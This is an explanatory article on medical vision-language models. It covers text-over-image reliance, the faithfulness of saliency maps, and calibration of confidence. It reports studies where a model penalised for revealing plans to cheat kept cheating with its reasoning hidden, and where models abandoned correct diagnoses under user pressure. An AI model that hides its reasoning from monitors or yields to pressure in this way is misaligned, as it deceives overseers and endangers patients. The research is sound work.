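Text can change an answer even when it contains no information about the current film. In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues placed up to five invented earlier reports before the current film and text. Four did not involve the chest, such as reports of a brain MRI and a knee X-ray. The fifth was a report of an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. If the current film was abnormal, all the added reports were normal, and vice versa.

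With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. Accuracy fell further in smaller models, from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, which Google trained for medical use. The two large commercial models were good at ignoring a report on a knee X-ray, but they followed a false report that appeared to describe the current film. With models of this standard, the main risk for a hospital that automatically adds old records to the prompt is a report filed under the wrong patient.

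The same researchers asked for the same decision in four ways: as a plain question, as instructions to an assistant, as a formal request and as a checklist. They measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the answers agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In the experiment with conflicting images and text, GPT-5 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.76. Janus-Pro, a small open model, scored 0.05, so its answers to the four wordings agreed barely more often than chance.

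A sentence that makes no claim about an image can still change a model's answer. When Park and Park added a textbook description of bleeding to their prompt, FundusExpert-1B recognised drusen in 72% of the photographs that showed them, compared with 82% without the description. The difference is only five photographs, but a description of drusen also shifted answers towards drusen. Similarly, a doctor who writes "please exclude pneumonia" on the 79-year-old's request may make a model slightly more likely to report pneumonia.

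### Why training may favour the text

A VLM often learns more easily from text than from images, because developers usually train its language model on an enormous amount of writing before connecting it to an image encoder. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the VLM then gets to the right answer in the easiest way, by using what it has already learned, but they did not test this explanation directly.

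A later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, may make the problem worse. The model attempts many questions, and a program rewards it whenever its final answer matches the answer key. Suppose a question mentions a long smoking history and a weight loss of ten kilograms, and the right answer is "lung cancer". The model earns the same reward whether it finds the tumour on the scan or guesses from the history, so training strengthens whichever method it used. Training favours examining the scan over guessing from the text only when the text is insufficient or misleading.

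Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this effect in three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. One had no medical training, one had been trained with rewards on medical questions without images, and one had been trained with rewards on medical questions with images. They asked each version 400 questions, first with the right image and then with a random image from the same set.

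| Version | Accuracy with the right image | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Rewards on text questions | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| Rewards on image questions | 58.8% | 39.8% |

The version trained with rewards on image questions was slightly more accurate than the original, but the gain was only about nine questions and could easily be chance. Its answers also depended less on the image. The number of changed answers fell by about 34, which is less likely to be chance. The version trained without images remained as sensitive to them as the original, so rewards for correct answers don't always make a model rely less on the image. One possible reason is that practice on image questions whose wording gives away the answer teaches a model that it can skip the image, while practice on text alone teaches it nothing about whether to use images.

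Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account of the same research, describes one case in which the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. The version trained on text questions responded that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver, but then described a normal liver. The version trained on image questions was less sensitive to images on average, but it detected this obvious mismatch and gave no assessment of the liver.

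If rewards for guessable answers are part of the cause, developers could train on examples where guessing fails. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes training with "hard negatives", images that closely resemble the right one but belong to a different case. A model cannot determine from the text alone which of two such images it has received.

### A check for one patient

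All these experiments describe a model's habits over many patients. A doctor with one answer in hand can borrow their method by running the case three times: with the film only, with the text only, and with both. Software could do this automatically and show the three answers side by side. For the 79-year-old, the results might look like this:

| Film only | Text only | Both | What her doctor could conclude |
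|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Heart failure | The answer followed the text. Look at the film again, and check the date and the name on the old report. |
| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pneumonia | The answer followed the film. Consider whether she has both conditions. |
| Cannot tell | Heart failure | Heart failure | The film added little, so the answer mostly repeats the record. |
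| Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart failure | Either input would have been enough, and the check cannot show which one the model used. |

A disagreement does not mean that the model has made a mistake, since the history should sometimes change its answer. The doctor can use the result to decide what to investigate. If it matches the first row, she can repeat the run with the symptoms but without last year's report to find out which part of the text changed the answer.

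The prompt for the text-only run should state that there is no image, or the model may invent one and describe it. Some models will refuse to answer without an image, as Gemma-4-26B did for every question about a finding when Lotfinia and colleagues gave it no film. Answers can also vary between runs, so each version of the case needs several runs. Repeating only the complete case doesn't show whether the model used the scan, because it can give the same answer each time by relying on the same old report. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) found in *Conviction Without Evidence* that the stability of a model's verdict is independent of how much it relies on the image.

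Asadi and colleagues describe a related check in a companion study of models that read heart images. A controlling program compared each model's answers with its answers to rephrased questions and to questions without the image. The complete system produced no mirages and was as accurate as before, although the individual models still produced them. This supports using the comparison to catch a missing or ignored image, but it doesn't show that the comparison catches a model that has read the film and then followed a misleading report instead.

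GPT-5's results in the conflict study allow a rough estimate of how the three-run check would perform. With ordinary, matching text, it was right for 67% of patients from the film alone and 83% from the text alone. The question had only two possible answers, normal or abnormal. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 1,000 patients would divide as follows:

| | Patients | Text-only answer wrong |
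|---|---|---|
| Film-only and text-only answers disagree | 388 | 114 (29%) |
| Film-only and text-only answers agree | 612 | 56 (9%) |

Since GPT-5 mostly followed the text when it had both inputs, the last column is also a fair guide to the errors in its combined answers. A disagreement would roughly triple the chance that the answer was wrong, and the check would flag about two thirds of the errors. But a doctor would also have to look again at nearly four films in ten, and most of those answers would be right. The check's usefulness depends mainly on how well the model reads films without the text. If it could read 90% of them correctly, the share of patients flagged would fall to about 24%, and the check would catch nine errors in ten.

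Real cases would be harder than this estimate assumes, because most have more than two possible diagnoses and the text often gives only the reason for the scan. None of these studies tested whether clinicians made better decisions when given the three answers.

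## Can an explanation show what the decision rested on?

Running a case with and without the X-ray can show whether the X-ray changed the model's answer, but not which part of it mattered. Developers offer several kinds of explanation that are meant to show this. Some are computed from the model's internal values, such as a coloured overlay on the X-ray. Others are text the model writes about its own answer.

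An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An overlay may mark the hazy area in the 79-year-old's lung even though hiding that area would leave the model's answer unchanged. Comparing an explanation with a radiologist's opinion tests only whether it is plausible, so researchers have to change the evidence and run the model again to test whether it is faithful.

### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

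A saliency map is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the output. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, was designed for convolutional networks. By its last layers, such a network has reduced the film to a set of small grids, often 7 by 7 squares. Each grid has high values wherever the network detected a particular pattern. To explain the output "pneumonia", Grad-CAM takes four steps:

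1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if each value in each grid rose slightly. These quantities are called gradients.
2. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives one weight per grid.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together, square by square.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the film and colours it.

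In symbols, with Aₖ for grid k and αₖ for its weight:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At the square over the hazy area, their values are 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At a square over the heart, the values are 1 and 5, so the total is −0.5, which is set to zero. The hazy area turns red and the heart stays uncoloured.

The map shows only roughly where the model found its evidence, because each square covers about 2% of the film. It doesn't show how the model interpreted that evidence. A red patch looks the same whether the model treated the haze as infection or as fluid. Software also usually scales the colours so that the strongest area is red, even when the whole image had little influence. So a model that took "heart failure" from last year's report could still produce a vivid map of the 79-year-old's chest.

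For VLMs, developers often display attention weights instead, which show how much the model drew on each image token while producing its answer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Harrison.ai's report on its radiology model, includes an example in which the attention map highlights different areas of the same X-ray depending on whether the model is asked about a collapsed lung or rib fractures. The company acknowledges that attention weights are not faithful explanations by themselves.

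### Tests against radiologists' outlines

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a saliency map that reflected that learning should have changed completely. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, because they mostly traced edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed the test, which shows that its maps depend on the network's training but not that they mark the right evidence.

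For chest X-rays, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best, but all seven methods matched them less well than a separate group of radiologists did, especially for small or irregular findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a similar gap on 520 findings. The strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside it for 88.8%.

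Some classifiers do better. A Thai system's maps located 77.9% of abnormalities in 4,549 cases, according to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026). But the maps were broad, and for lung nodules only about 13% of the highlighted area lay over the nodule.

A map can also score well without using the patient's film. In the 2026 comparison, the convolutional network's map found an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the hospital where the network was developed, but the heart is large and always in about the same place. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad checked for this by comparing four VLMs' maps with templates of where each disease usually appears. On typical cases the maps were no more accurate than the templates, according to iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). Only the unusual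 cases showed that two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, had located the finding in the image itself. A map that marks the usual place is therefore weak evidence that the model found anything there.

In the same study, two radiologists judged maps for 124 cases. They preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the areas other radiologists had marked. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports the researchers' explanation that a broader map may help a radiologist judge how far a disease extends. The maps became less accurate when the team removed diagnostic information, so the study's principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map.

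An attention map that looks wrong may be more useful than one that looks right, because it can expose a bad reason for the model's answer. Experts graded 116 attention maps for *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) and found 54.3% acceptable, but 26.7% missed the disease, mostly because they marked hardware such as pacemaker leads. Patients with pacemakers often have heart disease, so a model could learn to diagnose heart failure from the lead. A mark on the lead is evidence of this only if the map faithfully shows what the model used, and an expert's grade can't establish whether it does.

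### Hiding the evidence

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the faithfulness of attention maps directly. The researchers divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey and recorded how much the model's answer changed. If a map were faithful, covering the squares with the most attention would change the answer most.

The correlation between the two was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's was +0.06. All three are so close to zero that the maps gave almost no information about which squares mattered. Five other ways of producing maps for MedGemma did no better. LLaVA-RAD's correlation was +0.14, but the model gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence for a map to show.

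Covering one square at a time can miss evidence that spreads over several squares, because the uncovered squares still show it. This could explain some of the weak correlations. The study reports that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed, but the difference between them and MedGemma is also smaller than that suggests. One classifier's maps peaked inside the radiologist's outline for 37.5% of findings, and the best of MedGemma's maps did so at least as often.

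Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoided the problem of scattered evidence by first finding cases where they knew what the answer rested on. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor repainted the marked area to remove the finding.
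3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the film.

This left 1,880 cases of yes-or-no answers from six open VLMs. The researchers then measured how well the region each method highlighted matched the marked area. They divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 100%.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
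|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Covering small patches in turn | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Asking the model where its evidence is | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention scored fairly well on ImaGenome because it marked nearly everything. It covered 99.9% of the correct area, but only 39% of the area it marked was correct. Part of the poor results came from the cut-off used to turn a map into a box. Adjusting the cut-off for each model raised three of the methods to averages of 25% to 26% across the three collections, still well below MedFocus at 38%.

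Training a model on data about where radiologists look doesn't reliably make its maps match their attention. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a model trained partly on radiologists' visual attention. On 300 new X-rays, the average correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention was zero, compared with 0.08 without this training.

### Naming the evidence

MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, names an anatomical region as well as showing its location. It divides the film into 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blacks out each region, and some combinations of regions, and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. The region that causes the largest fall when blacked out becomes the explanation. For the 79-year-old, the result might be "heart failure: outline of the heart". If the probability never falls by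 more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the entire film.

MedFocus changes the film and measures the effect, which gives better evidence of what the decision rested on than attention weights do. But it is limited by its list of regions. "Right lung" doesn't distinguish haze from a nodule, and the list comes from ImaGenome, the collection on which MedFocus did best. On VinDr-CXR, it did only slightly better than covering small patches of the film.

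Other methods look for clinical concepts inside the model. Researchers can compare the vectors that a model computes for films with and without fluid around the lung, and treat the difference as a "direction" that represents fluid. They can then subtract that direction from a patient's vectors to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Harrison.ai reports that subtracting a concept's direction lowered the model's score for that concept in every case it tested. This is evidence that each direction affects the score for its own concept, but a doctor who asks why the model diagnosed heart failure needs to know whether subtracting the fluid direction changes that diagnosis.

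### Boxes and similar cases

Some report-drafting models attach a rectangle, called a bounding box, to each finding. For example, MAIRA-2 can write "hazy opacity at the right lung base" and give the coordinates of a box there. This lets a radiologist check the sentence quickly, and a box over healthy lung reveals a mistake. But the box is another output of the model, like the sentence itself. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) describes how MAIRA-2 can also write its findings without boxes, so the model may not have based the sentence on the area inside the box.

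General models often place a box where a finding usually occurs rather than where it is in the scan. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed location but poorly on those that can appear anywhere, and it sometimes placed findings in anatomically implausible locations. The Hyderabad study showed the same weakness, which matters most for findings such as nodules, where the doctor most needs to know the location.

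If software shows the 79-year-old's doctor that four of five similar past patients had heart failure, the doctor learns something about similar patients but not why the model gave its answer. The software turns the patient's data into a vector, compares it with stored vectors from earlier patients and displays the closest matches. Cases may match for the wrong reason, such as portable films taken at the same bedside angle. The matches may also have played no part in the diagnosis. *MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves guidelines, articles and past cases with a search tool separate from the VLM that reasons about the patient. The search tool determines what counts as similar, so the matches don't show which cases the VLM would treat as alike.

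### Dividing the credit between film and text

None of these methods shows how much of an answer came from the text. Shapley values, which economists devised to share out the gains from cooperation, can divide a prediction among all its inputs. The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. With one film and one text, there are four:

| Input | Probability of heart failure |
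|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Film only | 20% |
| Text only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

If the film comes first, it adds 10 percentage points and the text then adds 70. If the text comes first, it adds 30 and the film then adds 50. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

film = (10 + 50) ÷ 2 = 30 points

text = (30 + 70) ÷ 2 = 50 points

The two values add up to 80 points, the full rise from 10% to 90%. But the film alone added 10 points and the text alone added 30. The other 40 appeared only when the model had both, and the method splits them equally between the film and the text. Some tools, such as InterSHAP, report such interactions separately.

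The values are also misleading when the inputs contain overlapping evidence. If either input alone had given 90%, each would get 40 points, and the doctor might conclude that the film was essential, even though removing it would have left the output at 90%.

The values also depend on what replaces a missing input. A blank film, an average film and another patient's film can give different results, and some models behave oddly without an image, as IRENE did. Dividing credit among 20 facts in a record also takes more than a million combinations, so software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

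Dash, Bewoor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis*, combined SHAP for clinical facts with a version of Grad-CAM for images. They describe the two explanations as aligned and report that the explanations highlighted relevant tumour regions and established risk factors. This makes the explanations plausible, but a model that had learned those risk factors and ignored the scan could still have produced a map over the tumour.

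### What would change the answer?

Software can find a counterfactual explanation in text by deleting or rewording one fact at a time. For images, an editing model can repaint part of the film, as in Xiong and colleagues' checks. When done properly, this is the most direct way to find out what an answer depended on, because the explanation comes from an experiment on the model.

For the great majority of answers Xiong and colleagues tested, repainting the marked area could not establish that the model had used it. Only 2.3% of questions passed all three of their checks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a version with medical training. The checks are strict, and many questions dropped out because the model got them wrong. Also, when two signs each support a diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both.

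An edit can also add a new clue to the image. If repainted lung has a slightly artificial texture, the model may react to the texture rather than the missing haze. Checking that edits elsewhere in the image don't change the model's answer helps rule this out, and a hospital's software would need the same check for every patient.

### Models built to be explainable

Instead of explaining a finished model, some developers build one that can use only the evidence it displays. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, did this for several diseases, including a model that predicts whether COVID-19 will be severe from CT scans and 81 clinical facts. A selector network chooses 30 of 100 patches from the patient's scan images and 20 of the clinical facts, and a classifier makes the prediction from those alone. Training favours selections that predict the outcome well while containing little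 other information. In simplified form, it minimises

−I(outcome; selected data) + β × I(selected data; all data)

where I measures how much information two things share and β sets the balance between the two aims.

SMILE was right for 92.4% of patients, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested faithfulness, but only for images. They kept the selected patches, removed the rest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. It fell by 30.2% with SMILE's patches, 48.1% with patches chosen by SHAP and 36.4% with those chosen by LIME, which approximates a model with a simpler one around a single case. But SHAP and LIME were applied to a different model, which had not been trained to work from a few patches. A 30% fall is also surprisingly large for SMILE, because its classifier should have been using only the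 selected patches anyway. One possible reason is that the selector chose different patches once part of the scan was missing.

The design has two further gaps. First, SMILE picks patches from the scan for every patient, even when the prediction rests entirely on blood tests, so the patches don't show that the scan affected the prediction. Second, the selector processes the whole scan before choosing, so it could in principle learn to encode "severe" in its choice of patches. The classifier could then respond to that pattern rather than to what the patches contain.

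A similar design for mammograms selects 15 patches. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) reports that it located abnormalities better than Grad-CAM maps from other models, which often marked harmless structures such as the nipple. This comparison tests only location, so it has the same limits as the tests against radiologists' outlines.

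The routing model described earlier has a separate route for each combination of inputs and displays a weight for each of its ten routes. On average, the largest weights went to the route that combines the notes and X-ray with vital signs and laboratory results. A high weight on that route doesn't show a doctor whether the notes or the X-ray counted for more.

Switching off routes was more informative. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* reports the effect on F1 scores:

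| Condition | All inputs | Without X-rays | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The study interprets the collapse for strokes as a sign that the model relied on a shortcut. That may be so, but a chest X-ray doesn't show the brain, and a doctor would record a patient's sudden weakness or the result of a head scan in the notes. The test identifies what the model depended on, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether depending on it was medically sound. The results are also for groups of patients, so they don't establish that the weights displayed for one patient predict how switching off a route would change that patient's result.

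### Written reasoning and cited evidence

A VLM can write out its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The stated plans largely disappeared, but the model still often cheated. The experiment was not medical, but a diagnostic model trained to write reasoning that doctors approve of may similarly learn to leave out the reasons they would object to.

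Zang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning*, trained a model to arrange its reasoning as premises and conclusions, with a program that penalised contradictions and unsupported steps. Two experts found its explanations more coherent than other models', and the explanations helped them spot wrong inferences. The researchers also scored how much the wording overlapped with reference explanations. Their model scored 41.6 and OpenAI's o1 scored 41.2, although their model answered 77.1% of questions correctly and o1 answered 56.3%. This measure is unlikely to detect unfaithful reasoning, since it hardly separated two models with such different accuracy. Neither the measure nor the experts' review tested whether the stated premises had determined the answer.

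MedTRACE goes further by giving cited evidence a defined role in the calculation. The system starts with several possible diagnoses and uses tools to search the record, mark areas of the image and look up guidelines. It classes each result as supporting or contradicting a diagnosis, and updates the probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp[η(support − contradiction)]

The constant η sets how much weight the evidence gets. In one example, hazy areas on an X-ray first suggested pneumonia. The system then found no fever, a normal white cell count, an enlarged heart and a high level of BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. This evidence raised the probability of heart failure from 39% to 89%, multiplying the odds by about 13. A doctor can check each finding in the record.

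Besides accuracy, Lu and colleagues tested how well the cited evidence matched experts' annotations. It scored 78.6 out of 100 on the F1 measure, compared with 70.4 for the best competing system. That shows the system cites what experts would cite. They did not remove the cited evidence to see whether the diagnosis changed. Another experiment suggests that it often wouldn't, because a version without the evidence memory was still right in 78.8% of cases, compared with 81.7% for the full system. The starting probabilities come from combining the scan and record in an ordinary fusion step, which the list of evidence doesn't explain.

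### Asking a model why

When a doctor asks a chatbot to explain an answer, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including that answer. The explanation will tend to support the answer, however the model reached it. It is not a record of the earlier computation, but it may still be useful because the doctor can check any facts it cites.

An explanation can be just as specific when the answer is wrong as when it is right. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 432 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT missed every case. In one, Qwen's explanation was that a collapsed lung would leave a clear space beside the chest wall, that there was no such space, and that the lungs looked fully inflated. This correctly describes how to look for the condition, but a model that misses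 it on all 432 X-rays cannot be basing its answer on whether the space is there.

A model's stated reasons can also contradict its answer, as when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an image was missing but still gave melanoma as the diagnosis. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports many such contradictions when a user disputed a correct answer. The researchers asked four small open VLMs 400 yes-or-no questions about real scans. Whenever a model was right, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten messages. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription stating the wrong answer.

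The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across all the conversations, including some where the models had been told that the documents were synthetic, about two thirds of the changes came after the first objection. The models' first answers were right only about 68% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the abandoned answers may have been guesses. Some of the switching may also be instability, since Qwen3-VL-8B changed to the right answer in 47% of cases where the user had agreed with its wrong one.

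A model could reject the fake prescription in words and still switch to the wrong answer. In one conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified two kidneys on a CT scan. It then replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but switched to the wrong answer in the same reply. In 385 conversations, this model rejected the prescription while still giving the right answer, and in 77% of them it later switched to the wrong one. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figure was only 11%, and the fake prescription made that model less likely to switch, perhaps because the odd document redirected it to the scan.

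A single sentence in a model's hidden instructions can also change these results. When a user cited specialist colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gave in 77.8% of the time, but this fell to 47.3% when the instructions stated that all documents were synthetic. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way in two products with different instructions.

Larger models may be less likely to change their answers under social pressure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models under seven kinds of pressure and found GPT-4o highly robust, while models with medical training tended to be both less accurate and easier to sway. Its 4,995 test items include only questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer, so the results can't show how often doctors would encounter the problem, though they can be used to rank models.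 A doctor who doubts an answer can reduce the pressure on the model by asking again in a new conversation without revealing which diagnosis she prefers.

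## How far can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Software might show the 79-year-old's doctor "heart failure, 90%". If the doctor could rely on that number, she would know that about one in ten such answers is wrong, and could decide how carefully to check this one. Software can calculate the number in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Where the number comes from

A model with a fixed list of diagnoses, such as IRENE, computes a score for each one and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a probability, but the conversion doesn't make it accurate. According to *MedFormer-UR* (2026), such models are often overconfident, particularly on ambiguous or unfamiliar images.

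A vision-language model's token probabilities are another possible source of confidence scores, but Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that each is the probability of a piece of text, not of a diagnosis. The model might write "heart failure", "cardiac failure" or "fluid from a weak heart", so the probability is split among these wordings. The problem is smaller for yes-or-no questions, because software can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

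Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of its answers, and count how often it gives the most common answer. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked each question 20 times and used a second language model to group answers with the same meaning. If 18 of the 20 answers meant heart failure, the confidence would be 90%. This measures how consistent the answers are but doesn't show whether they are based on the scan.

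Several different models can also vote, but this adds information only if they make different mistakes. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the errors of six models on 856 chest X-rays. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they always failed on the same cases. Combining all six removed up to 84.8% of invented findings but also missed more real ones.

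Finally, the model can write a percentage after its answer, which is the easiest confidence number for a chatbot user to get. But the model generates this percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and Byun and colleagues warn that it may reflect how the model follows the instruction to give a number rather than how uncertain the model is.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A score of 50% can have two different causes. The 79-year-old's hazy film may fit pneumonia and heart failure equally well, in which case even an excellent model should be unsure. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and noise, low contrast and disagreement between expert readers contribute to it. Alternatively, the film may show a rare disease or come from a scanner not represented in the model's training data. The uncertainty is then epistemic, and more training data could reduce it. *Uncertainty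 Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-imaging models, describes epistemic uncertainty as a question of whether a model has enough experience with this kind of case.

If the film is ambiguous, the doctor needs another test, such as a CT scan or a blood test for heart failure. But if the film is unfamiliar to the model, a radiologist may be able to read it easily.

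Developers can estimate each kind by training several models separately and comparing their answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the probability p is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. The entropy of the models' average prediction gives the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies estimates the part due to ambiguity, and the remainder comes from disagreement between the models. In this invented example, four models estimate the chance of heart failure for two patients:

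| Four models' estimates | Average | Total uncertainty | From ambiguity | From disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Software that displayed only the average would show 50% for both patients. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful but not dependable. Models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that in large networks the disagreement can disappear entirely. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle this kind of case. A single percentage written by a chatbot doesn't separate the two kinds.

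### Measuring calibration

Nobody can check a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, on one patient, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort many answers into groups with similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

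Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.20, which means the model's confidence is wrong by 20 percentage points on average. Here it is always too high, so the model is overconfident. A low ECE can still hide problems, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a group of predictions. A model might be underconfident for young patients and overconfident for people like the 79-year-old, but look well calibrated overall.

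A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models are each right 65% of the time. The first gives 65% confidence for every answer, so its ECE is 0, but a doctor can't use that confidence to find the mistakes. The second gives 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is about 0.34, but a doctor who knew this pattern could identify every mistake.

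Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, just as they use it to measure how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it. A model scores 0.5 if its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. This ranking matters when a hospital wants software to pass its least certain cases to a clinician, while calibration matters when a doctor combines the stated confidence with other evidence.

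### How overconfident are medical models?

Byun and colleagues tested eight open VLMs on 2,012 questions from three public collections. The questions covered the type of scan, the organ and any abnormality, and 670 of them needed only a yes or no. Confidence in this table is the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
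| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

All eight models were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to a question about 19 times out of 20 but was right on only 65% of the questions. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family. The larger model was better calibrated in eight of 15 comparisons and worse in seven.

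Changing the prompt also made little difference. The researchers asked models to reason step by step, warned them that confident mistakes would count against them, and asked for their confidence in a separate message, but none of these changes helped consistently. Asking for three possible answers, each with a probability, lowered the ECE of stated confidence on open questions, but only from 0.419 to 0.356.

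Calibration varies widely among newer and commercial models. When Wang and Li asked for a confidence percentage with each answer about a chest X-ray, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. The older Qwen2-VL had an ECE of 0.725. It gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers, and nearly three quarters of those answers contained an error. Wang and Li counted any invented or missed finding as an error, which is a strict standard for an answer that describes a whole film.

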